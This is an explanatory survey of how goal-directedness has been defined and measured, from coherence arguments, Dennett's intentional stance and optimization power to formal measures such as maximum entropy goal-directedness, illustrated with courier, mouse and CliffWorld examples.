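# Behavioral measures of goal-directedness in language models, compared with earlier definitions

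## What goal-directedness meant before it was measured in language models

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system directs its behavior toward a goal. Psychologists have studied it for more than fifty years as the opposite of habit. After an experimenter moves the food in a maze, a rat acting out of habit keeps taking the old route, while a goal-directed rat changes its route. The concept matters more in AI safety research, because most of the scenarios that worry researchers involve a system pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Many proposed remedies also concern goals. Some researchers try to teach a system the right goal or to keep its goal open to correction, and a few would rather build systems that pursue no goals.

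The question became practical with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People now also use them as agents to carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2024, several groups have tried to quantify how goal-directed such a model is. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts the model's actions. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) compares the model's performance with what its own capabilities would allow. Other groups look at how consistent a model's choices are. All of these groups inherited ideas about goals from an older discussion, mostly among philosophers and AI safety researchers, who disagreed with one another and did not have language models particularly in mind.

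### Some vocabulary, and a courier

A bicycle courier has to take a parcel to one address. She passes five junctions on the way and can choose among four roads at each. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, at the third junction in the rain, she might have a 70% chance of taking the canal road and a 10% chance of taking each of the other three. A policy completely describes what she does and would do, but it doesn't include her reasons.

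A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much someone wants them. The customer's might give 1 to a parcel at the right door before noon and 0 to everything else. A reward function scores each step instead, for instance by giving a fraction of a point for each street nearer to the door. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the average score weighted by probability. If the canal road gets the parcel there before noon nine times in ten and the main road eight times in ten, their expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.8. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected utility available. The *random baseline* picks each available action with equal probability. With four roads at each of five junctions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 routes. If only one ends at the right door, a courier who follows the random baseline delivers the parcel about once in 1,024 attempts.

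*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Four equally likely roads give an entropy of 2 bits, the 70–10–10–10 split above gives about 1.36 bits, and always taking the same road gives 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 2 bits are about 1.39 nats. Low entropy does not prove that a courier has a goal, since one who turns left at every junction is perfectly predictable but may never make a delivery.

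The last distinction is between *capability*, what a system can do when it applies itself, and *propensity*, what it tends to do. Our courier can ride the route in twelve minutes, but on most mornings she takes thirty because she stops for coffee. Someone who sees only her delivery times cannot tell whether she is a weak rider or does not much care when the parcel arrives. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in measuring goal-directedness.

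### Coherence

Choices are coherent if they could all come from maximizing one utility function. The usual argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose a courier prefers evening shifts to nights, nights to mornings, and mornings to evenings, and would pay a dollar for each swap to a shift she prefers. If she starts the week with the morning shift, she would pay to swap it for the night shift, then the evening shift, then the morning shift again. She would then have her original shift and three dollars less.

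1. A colleague offers her the night shift for the morning shift and a dollar. She prefers nights to mornings, so she accepts.
2. He offers her the evening shift for the night shift and a dollar. She prefers evenings to nights, and accepts again.
3. He offers her the morning shift for the evening shift and a dollar. She prefers mornings to evenings, and accepts.

She now has the shift she started with and three dollars less, though she preferred each trade to keeping what she had. Her colleague can then offer her the same trades again. Under the general definition in *There are no coherence theorems*, a critical essay on this family of arguments, one strategy dominates another if the other is worse in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none. Refusing all three trades therefore dominates accepting them.

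Coherence arguments usually rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about agents who choose among gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, she chooses as if she had assigned each outcome a number and maximized the expected value of that number. One of the axioms, transitivity, rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. One can read the theorem as a result about compression. Without the axioms, describing an agent's preferences among ten outcomes takes a list of 45 pairwise choices. If her preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. Gambles over those outcomes add infinitely many options to compare, but if she satisfies all the axioms, ten numbers are still enough to describe her preferences. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

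Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the old argument for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed. The argument starts from the premise that, whatever you care about, you do best by assigning consistent values to things and maximizing their expected sum. A very capable system would notice and repair any inconsistency that people could notice in it, so people should expect it to look like a maximizer of expected utility. The argument concludes that such maximizers pursue goals relentlessly.

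In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty. His construction, which Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, credits to earlier work, takes any policy at all and defines a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects the full point at every step, so no other policy can beat it. A courier who rides around at random is therefore maximizing a function that rewards exactly the turns she takes. (If a run can end early, a courier might deviate once to keep riding and collect more points later, so the function has to give no points after the first deviation.) Shah's own examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All of them count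 as maximizers of expected utility and none can be money-pumped, but hardly anyone would say that they have goals.

How much behavior coherence rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are states of the world at an instant, coherence rules out some behavior, but a utility function cannot express many things that people care about, such as how a result came about. If outcomes are entire histories, no behavior can violate coherence. When a courier gives up a morning shift on Monday and then buys it back, the two shifts are parts of different histories, so her conduct doesn't show that she ranked the same thing inconsistently. Richard Ngo considered both readings and concluded that coherence is informative about real behavior only if preferences are restricted to those that humans find relevant, and that one may then as well talk about goals directly.

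Shah argued only that the coherence theorems don't let anyone infer goals from intelligence. He agreed that people might build goal-directed systems on purpose, and he expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. Defenders of the older argument have replied that he missed its point. They read it as the claim that if an agent already cares about results, expected utility is the right mathematics for it. They also argue that training in an environment that scores later outcomes will eliminate strategies that run in circles, even if some unusual preference over histories would have justified them. That seems right, but this reply depends on a premise about what the training rewards, and Shah had said that some such premise was needed.

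Grace grants that coherence arguments exclude no behavior, but she holds that they can still change which behaviors are probable. On her account, an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent to fit its conduct. A courier who circles the block all morning because she loves circling has no reason to change. If she wants the parcel delivered and circles because her preferences are inconsistent, she is losing something she values and has a reason to change, even though an observer could write down a utility function that makes the circling optimal. AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, also published a companion article, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* It concludes that the resulting pressure is greater than zero but possibly too weak to matter, and that it applies only to things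 that have preferences.

An agent with inconsistent values can find reasons to become more coherent, but it can also find reasons to become less coherent, so the direction of this pressure is unclear. People do seem to become more consistent as they reflect, though nobody has a clear explanation of why an alien mind should. Writers on AI had cited theorems to show that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take their axioms as premises, and their proof does not use dominated strategies.

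Grace's reply is of limited use for measuring goal-directedness from behavior. It concerns what agents are likely to become, and it depends on knowing their actual preferences, which someone observing only their behavior doesn't know. Shah's construction is therefore still a problem for measurement, because under any definition that accepts every utility function as a goal, every policy perfectly pursues some goal.

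### The intentional stance

One way around this problem is to ask whether a utility function explains a system's behavior, not only whether it fits. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every system can be modeled as a maximizer. He argues that when this model is the simplest or most efficient description of a system, the system will also seem goal-directed. A utility function that rewards the random courier for exactly the turns she takes is as long as a full record of her turns, so it doesn't simplify the description.

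The philosopher Daniel Dennett made usefulness the criterion decades earlier. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics, as weather forecasters do. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what its designer or evolution built it to do, which is how most people predict what a computer or an alarm clock will do. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and well, whatever its internal workings.

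Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, presents the intentional stance as combining parts of two familiar views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether she has a certain virus, an objective internal fact that observers can guess at. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether she has style or talent, which depends a good deal on who is judging. Dennett held that an observer has to adopt the stance to see the patterns, but that the patterns are real. He imagined a Martian who predicts human affairs by charting the path of every particle, and an Earthling who predicts the same events by asking what the people want. The Martian should be baffled that the Earthling is right so often with so little information. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably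 but with great vigor", absorbing physical disturbances that might as well be random, as when the courier's route varies with traffic and punctures but the parcel still arrives.

Dennett applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat, explaining that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would bring that about. He did not regard the thermostat as the equal of a person. In his account, they differ in how tightly they are tied to their surroundings. One can unhook a simple thermostat from the boiler and attach it to an engine, where it will regulate speed instead, because so little in it is specifically about temperature. Such substitutions are harder with a system that has richer senses and more varied behavior, because it registers the change of surroundings and goes into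 a new state that suits them.

Many readers have thought Dennett's account too broad because it counts a thermostat as having goals. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds what it calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical or mechanical account covers exactly those episodes. What unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. With a thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case, so the goal adds nothing. The condition changes Dennett's question from whether a goal predicts the behavior to whether it predicts the behavior better than the mechanism does, and later writers took up the second version. The physicist Max Tegmark defines goal-oriented behavior as behavior that is easier to explain by its effects than by its cause. Newton's laws are enough to explain a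 football's flight, but it is much simpler to explain the kick by saying that the player is trying to score than by describing her atoms.

Success is not part of the criterion, except at the lower limit. Someone watching a person play chess against a much stronger program can explain her moves by supposing that she wants to win, while still expecting her to lose. Dennett would attribute the difference between her play and a grandmaster's to their beliefs about the board, since both want to win.

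Dennett did not define "better". A prediction can be more accurate or take less computation, and he didn't say how to weigh one against the other, or how many errors would show that the intentional stance had failed. Human judgment is a poor substitute for such a rule. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions, had a very simple mechanical explanation, yet people became attached to it within minutes. People don't always favor the intentional stance, however. When Marchesi and colleagues asked people to explain a humanoid robot's actions, the answers leaned slightly toward the design stance. Later researchers tried to make the comparison exact. Laurent Orseau and colleagues, for example, computed whether an "agent" or a "device" better explains a trajectory.

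The most thoroughly formal of the older proposals came from Vanessa Kosoy, and it counts the saving in bits. Let π be the policy in question. Choose a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ, and consider every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by those standards. Then π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some choice of U and ζ, all those rivals satisfy

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

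K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and the D term is the number of bits needed to specify the beliefs, starting from a universal prior ζ₀. If the goal takes 200 bits to write down, the beliefs 300, and the shortest policy that performs as well 1,500, then g is 1,000, because the goal and beliefs together take 1,000 fewer bits than the policy. Shah's utility function is roughly as long as the policy π that it copies. Since π trivially performs as well as itself, the shortest policy that does so can be no longer than π, and g can be no greater than about zero. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so there is no general way to calculate g exactly for a courier or a computer program.

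### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky started from a different experience of prediction. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot tell which way he will turn at the next crossing, but you can be nearly certain where the two of you will end up. Dennett would have recognized the example. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, drew from the idea a measure of how small a target a process hits. It takes two ingredients: an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own preferences, and a way of measuring the space of outcomes, which for a finite number of them can be plain counting. If N outcomes are possible and n of them rank at least as high as the one that came about, then

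optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits.

The courier has 1,024 possible routes, each with its own end point. If she reaches the right door and no other outcome is as good, her result is in the best 1/1,024 and her optimization power is 10 bits, the same total as 2 bits for each of five junctions. If she leaves the parcel with a neighbor, and four outcomes, including this one, are at least as good, her optimization power is log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. An outcome in the middle of the ranking gives 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one she reached.

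The score depends on how the space of outcomes is measured. Suppose the streets slope so that a riderless bicycle would roll to the customer's door one time in four. Counting routes still gives 10 bits for the delivery, but weighting the outcomes by how often they would happen without the rider gives 2. A short summary in a later rerun of the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, uses the second version, which measures how unlikely the goal would be to be fulfilled without the process. Readers also complained that the measure ignores the resources a process uses, so a process that found the answer at once gets the same score as one that searched for a year. The measure also doesn't help with the ordering of outcomes, which the observer has to know beforehand. Fifteen years later, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing several candidate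 measures in the hope of finding one as universal as Claude Shannon's bit is for information.

Daniel Filan objected that such measures count things as optimizers that shouldn't qualify. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* considers definitions on which a system optimizes for something if there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or its parts were randomly scrambled. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle. Without the cap, the water could end up all over the room, and the inside of the bottle is a minute fraction of the places it could be. Measured in bits, the cap is therefore a powerful optimizer, even though it is just a piece of threaded plastic. Filan concluded that agency depends on how a system works inside, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap prominently in *Risks from Learned Optimization* to argue for looking at internals as well as behavior.

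In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described a failure in the opposite direction. The paper draws on Harry Frankfurt's examples from the philosophy of responsibility, in which people act of their own accord although they could not have done otherwise. A second courier might follow ours with a duplicate parcel, ready to step in if she fails. Our courier delivers her parcel with all the usual care, but the customer would have received the duplicate without her. She therefore gets no credit when the outcome is compared with what would have happened in her absence, even though the second courier's presence doesn't affect whether she is pursuing a goal.

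Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by how a process behaves, without comparing it to what would happen if the optimizer were absent. An optimizing system is a closed physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The system contains both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it works on, such as builders and the house they are building. A growing tree is also an optimizing system, as is a computer finding the square root of 2. The computer can do this by minimizing (x² − 2)², starting at x = 1 and repeatedly moving downhill by 0.05 times the slope. It passes through 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41 on its way to 1.4142. If someone changes the stored number to 1.6 halfway through, the next step brings it back to 1.42.

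Flint's definition handles the bottle cap fairly well, because nothing in the bottle will put the cap back if it is knocked off. The difference is still one of degree, since the capped bottle keeps its water through a good deal of shaking. A commenter on Filan's post made the same point by imagining a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on against determined opposition, while the plastic one stays on only in easy circumstances. Other readers objected that some optimizers do not move toward their target gradually, since a program that solves for the minimum by algebra jumps straight to it. Flint was defining optimizing systems, not goal-directedness, and he regarded goal-directed agents as a smaller class within those systems. Even that is doubtful in some cases, because a courier who tries hard but keeps getting lost seems goal-directed, yet does not reach the target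 as Flint's systems do.

### A checklist of intuitions

In their *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021), Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman collected what writers in this debate had assumed goal-directedness involves, and turned the five most common assumptions into tests for any proposed definition. They did not claim that the assumptions were true, but Shah and other readers still disliked the method. These readers would have preferred to look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and to drop the arguments if there was none. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to show that no such definition exists, and that a cluster of shared intuitions was a reasonable place to start.

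The list below includes those five intuitions, with the one on competence reformulated, and adds three from other parts of the older literature. The measures researchers have built for language models include some of these intuitions and leave out others.

1. Predictability from a goal. Knowing the goal should help an observer to predict the behavior, and should help more than knowing the mechanism does. This is Dennett's criterion and Tegmark's. Shah accepted it as an account of what people mean by goals but doubted that it reveals much about risk, and he pointed out that anyone who knows more about a particular AI system can usually do better than "it seeks X".

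2. A simple goal. Not every utility function may count as a goal, or else Shah's construction makes everything goal-directed. Human well-being should qualify, and "do whatever this policy does" should not. Shah admitted that he did not know how to draw the line in theory. Ngo suggested building goals out of the concepts that the system itself possesses, which presupposes that someone can find those concepts.

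3. Generalization. A goal-directed system adapts when its circumstances change, in the way that the goal-directed rat finds the food in its new place. The reviewers looked for a dissenting voice and found none, provided the system has some minimum of competence.

4. Far-sightedness. The longer the horizon over which a system weighs consequences, the more goal-directed it is. This is a local intuition. It turns up almost everywhere in writing on AI safety, where the feared plans are long ones, and has no special standing in Dennett or in neuroscience. A thermostat attends only to the present temperature.

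5. Pursuit separate from competence. Shimi argued in a post of 2020 that one may be bad at achieving one's goals and still be pursuing them; he called the property focus. The review keeps the idea but splits competence in two. How far a system can get should matter only up to the minimum at which its goal becomes visible at all. Efficiency, meaning how directly it moves toward the goal, should rise with goal-directedness. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers cast some doubt on that second half: they pick at random from the best few percent of actions, deliberately giving up efficiency, and are supposed to accomplish the goal all the same.

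6. Coherence. The system's choices should fit together. Coherence is missing from the review's five tests, which is understandable after Shah, though Ngo includes a version of it among his own criteria, where it means that a system is internally unified behind the plan it judges best. That is a good deal more than being safe from money pumps.

7. Rarity of the outcome. A goal-directed system brings about results that would be improbable without it. The intuition comes from Yudkowsky and, with robustness added, from Flint. It sits badly with number 5, because a courier who tries her best and gets lost earns hardly any bits. Most of the authors in the review agree that goal-directedness is not simply optimization.

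8. A goal of the system's own. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who study agency in living things, refuse to count a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms that someone imposed from outside. Shah likewise thought that an agent which shows goal-directed behavior only because it is looking to another agent is not goal-directed itself. With language models the contrast is between a *given goal*, which a user assigns in the prompt, and an *intrinsic goal*, which the model pursues because of its training whether or not the prompt asks for it. By Barandiaran's standard, a model that did nothing but carry out given goals, however faithfully, would have none.

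## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behavior

Dennett did not specify how to score predictions made from the intentional stance. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers at DeepMind and several universities tried to make his idea precise. Their work led to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which draws heavily on two earlier proposals. One was to compare how well goals and mechanical rules explain a system's behavior, and the other was to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

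### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system as either a device, which follows a rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or an agent, which chooses the actions that best serve some goal. An observer can describe any system either way, so they compare which description gives a higher probability to what the system actually did.

Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case of goal-directedness, because the mechanical description, "heat the room if it is colder than the setting", and the goal, "keep the room near the setting", are about equally simple. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained a neural network that could play at a high level just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

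The observer starts with even odds. She lists the possible devices, gives each a prior weight, and averages the probabilities that they assign to the observed actions. She does the same for the possible agents, with one for each goal. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where the two M's are her averages. Real agents make mistakes, so each agent in the list picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't need to know ε, because she also averages over its possible values.

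Orseau and colleagues tried this with a triangle that moved along paths they chose on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanation could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table lists each explanation's score in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path. Lower scores are better.

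| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's direct path to the magenta balloon makes it about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. For the roundabout path to the blue balloon, the odds in favor of an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1, even though the triangle took almost twice as long as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detour. When the triangle changes direction halfway, the agent explanation is more likely only if the observer allows for agents that switch goals. If the observer assumes a single fixed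 goal, the agent explanation has a loss of 92.1, and the device explanation is more likely.

The random path shows a weakness in this kind of comparison. The observer concludes with 92% confidence that the triangle is a device, but neither explanation predicts the path well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have produced a total log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is lower than that of either explanation.

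The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If she includes every computable rule and gives shorter programs more weight, the devices include a program that simulates agents, so the device explanation can score worse than the agent explanation by at most a fixed amount, set by the simulator's length. If she also penalizes slow programs, the device explanation scores so poorly that almost everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing the goals to compensate. They accepted that the answer is relative to the observer.

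### Whether the system would adapt

A system judged only by what it does can appear goal-directed by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different consequences.

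The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will now head left, while a mouse that turns right out of habit will keep turning right, even though the two behaved identically before the change. An algorithm in the paper uses the results of many such experiments to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives that those decisions serve.

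Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces usually doesn't, because that policy no longer changes. A language model's weights are normally fixed after training too, but the model can respond to a change described in its prompt, so it could pass a test that a thermostat fails.

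Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on *Discovering Agents* and later on MEG, by which time they had several complaints about the earlier approach. Its algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which set how the other variables behave, but the definition doesn't specify which variables should get the label. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The algorithm was also hard to run on real systems, and it gave only a yes or a no, while Dennett thought of agency as a matter of degree.

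### From a utility function to a prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to defining goal-directedness by prediction. It counts a decision as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimizes that function. Calculating this requires specifying what behavior a utility function predicts. Predicting that the agent always takes the best action is too strict, because a single mistake would refute the prediction.

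Instead, they built a prediction for every level of competence. Suppose an observer knows only that a policy earns an expected utility of u. Many policies might earn exactly u, and she should expect the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice would assume something about the policy that she doesn't know. Repeating this for every expected utility that the environment allows gives a family of predictions, from the worst possible performance to the best, with the random baseline somewhere in between. MEG takes the member of the family that best predicts the observed actions and subtracts the accuracy of the random baseline:

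MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log (1 / number of actions) ) ]

Here π is the observed policy and π′ is any member of the family. The sum covers all of the policy's decisions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

For a single decision, every member of the family has the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′, s])

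where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, the prediction shifts toward actions with a higher expected utility, until only the best ones are left. A negative β favors the worse actions. Since MEG uses whichever β fits best, an agent that makes mistakes gets a lower β, and the mistakes don't refute the hypothesis.

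MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with another mouse. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees which side it is on, then moves left or right. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

1. The predicted probability of going toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
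2. The average log probability of what the mouse does is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. The random baseline gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the best β is infinite and the prediction is perfect. MEG is then 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores a little over a quarter of that maximum.

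With several decisions in a row, a prediction about the early ones has to allow for imperfect choices later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this in Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They work backward from the last step, replacing the expected utility in the formula for π_β with

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

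The second term is a softened maximum. When β is large, it is close to the value of the best next action, and when β is small and positive, it gives more weight to the other actions. The algorithm then compares the utility of the observed policy with that of the predicted policy. It raises β if the observed policy's utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. It stops when the two utilities are equal, which is also where the prediction is most accurate.

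For a given environment and utility function, MEG therefore depends only on the policy's expected utility. Suppose the courier with five junctions and 1,024 routes gets a utility of 1 for reaching the right door and 0 for ending up anywhere else. If she always delivers the parcel, MEG is 10 bits, the same as her optimization power. If she delivers it on half of all mornings, the best prediction assigns a probability of one half to the right route and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023, and MEG is about 4 bits. MEG is the same whether she leaves the parcel next door on the other mornings or takes it out of town. It would differ between these cases if the utility function gave partial credit for nearby doors.

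### Properties of the measure

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged, which matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, researchers often put a utility function into a formula like the one above without adjusting β. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utility function changes this to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior hasn't changed. MEG avoids this by halving β when the utility doubles.

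The multiplier can also be negative, so a policy gets the same score for a utility function as for its opposite. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats with respect to getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese is unlikely to be doing so by accident. They mention that one could instead give a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random. But minimizing a utility function doesn't always earn a high score. The courier has one way to deliver the parcel and 1,023 ways to fail, so if she never delivers it, she scores only about 0.001 bits.

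MEG is never below zero, and it is zero for the random baseline. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, because a longer task gives an observer more chances to see evidence, so a score of 5 nats that would be impressive in a short task might mean little in a long one.

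A policy also scores zero for any goal it can't influence. If nothing the courier does affects the weather, every policy earns the same expected utility from sunshine. The most random policy that earns this utility is the random baseline, so the goal of sunshine predicts the courier's behavior no better than the baseline does.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a result about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Suppose that the courier's choices affect the customer's satisfaction only through the parcel's arrival time. Her goal-directedness toward the arrival time must then be at least as great as her goal-directedness toward the customer's satisfaction. For any utility function over satisfaction, one can give each arrival time the average utility that follows from it. The new function ranks her policies the same way, so it makes the same predictions.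 MacDermott and colleagues call the arrival time a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because her behavior looks as if she wanted it for its own sake. The theorem would not apply to the arrival time alone if she could also please the customer by being polite. When it does apply, researchers don't have to look far into the future for evidence, since an agent with a goal for next week must be at least as goal-directed toward the relevant state of affairs tomorrow.

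### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often doesn't know which utility function to test. She may suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. In that case, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class can include every utility function that depends on target variables she chooses. For the mouse and the cheese, there are effectively only three, which assign higher utility to getting the cheese, higher utility to not getting it, or equal utility to both.

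Shah's objection that some utility function fits any policy applies again if the target variables include the policy's own actions. MEG avoids this by letting the observer leave out the actions and use, for example, only the states of the environment. The observer may need to include the instruction, however, if the system follows instructions. A courier who goes to a different address every day doesn't seem to favor any address, but her behavior is easy to predict from a utility function that compares the address on the parcel with where she leaves it. The same would be true of a language model given a goal.

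For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it together with β. This process may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### CliffWorld

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The goal square gives +10, the cliff squares −10 and every other square −1. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. They measured MEG with respect to these rewards (known utility) and with respect to any function of the squares that a small neural network could learn (unknown utility).

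One experiment mixed random moves into the optimal policy, and both scores fell toward zero at very different rates. With 10% random moves, the known-utility score was 2.4 and the unknown-utility score was 26.1. With 50%, they were 0.20 and 2.9. A fully optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 on known utility, so 10% random moves removed almost the whole score. The cliff probably explains this drop. Known-utility MEG depends only on total reward, and random moves beside a cliff lose so much reward that a policy that usually heads for the goal may earn little more than a much more random one. For the unknown-utility score, the neural network could learn other utility functions that predicted the same moves far better.

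The other experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four, extending it along the top row and down the last column, and measured the optimal policy's goal-directedness at each size.

| Goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Known-utility MEG tends to fall as a task becomes easier, but it can also rise. MacDermott and colleagues write that it decreased as their task became easier. More policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. In their figures, the score falls up to three goal squares, but then rises from 16.8 to 18.9. The definition allows this because an optimal policy's score depends on how many other policies are equally good, and adding a goal square can break ties as well as create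 them.

Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the optimal policy doesn't use the whole goal region. Even with four goal squares, it heads for the nearest ones, so it does just as well on a utility function that rewards only those squares. Because fewer policies do well on that narrower function, it predicts the agent's path more accurately and gives a higher score. This makes the measure harder to interpret, since the researchers trained the agent on the wide region but the highest-scoring goal is a narrower one that also fits its behavior.

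With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is slightly below the known-utility score of 37.8. If the network could represent the official rewards, the true maximum would be at least 37.8, so the search must sometimes have failed to find the best utility function.

### Limits, and the missing language model

Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so records of past behavior are not enough. The calculation may also be intractable in environments with many variables. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and described them as preliminary.

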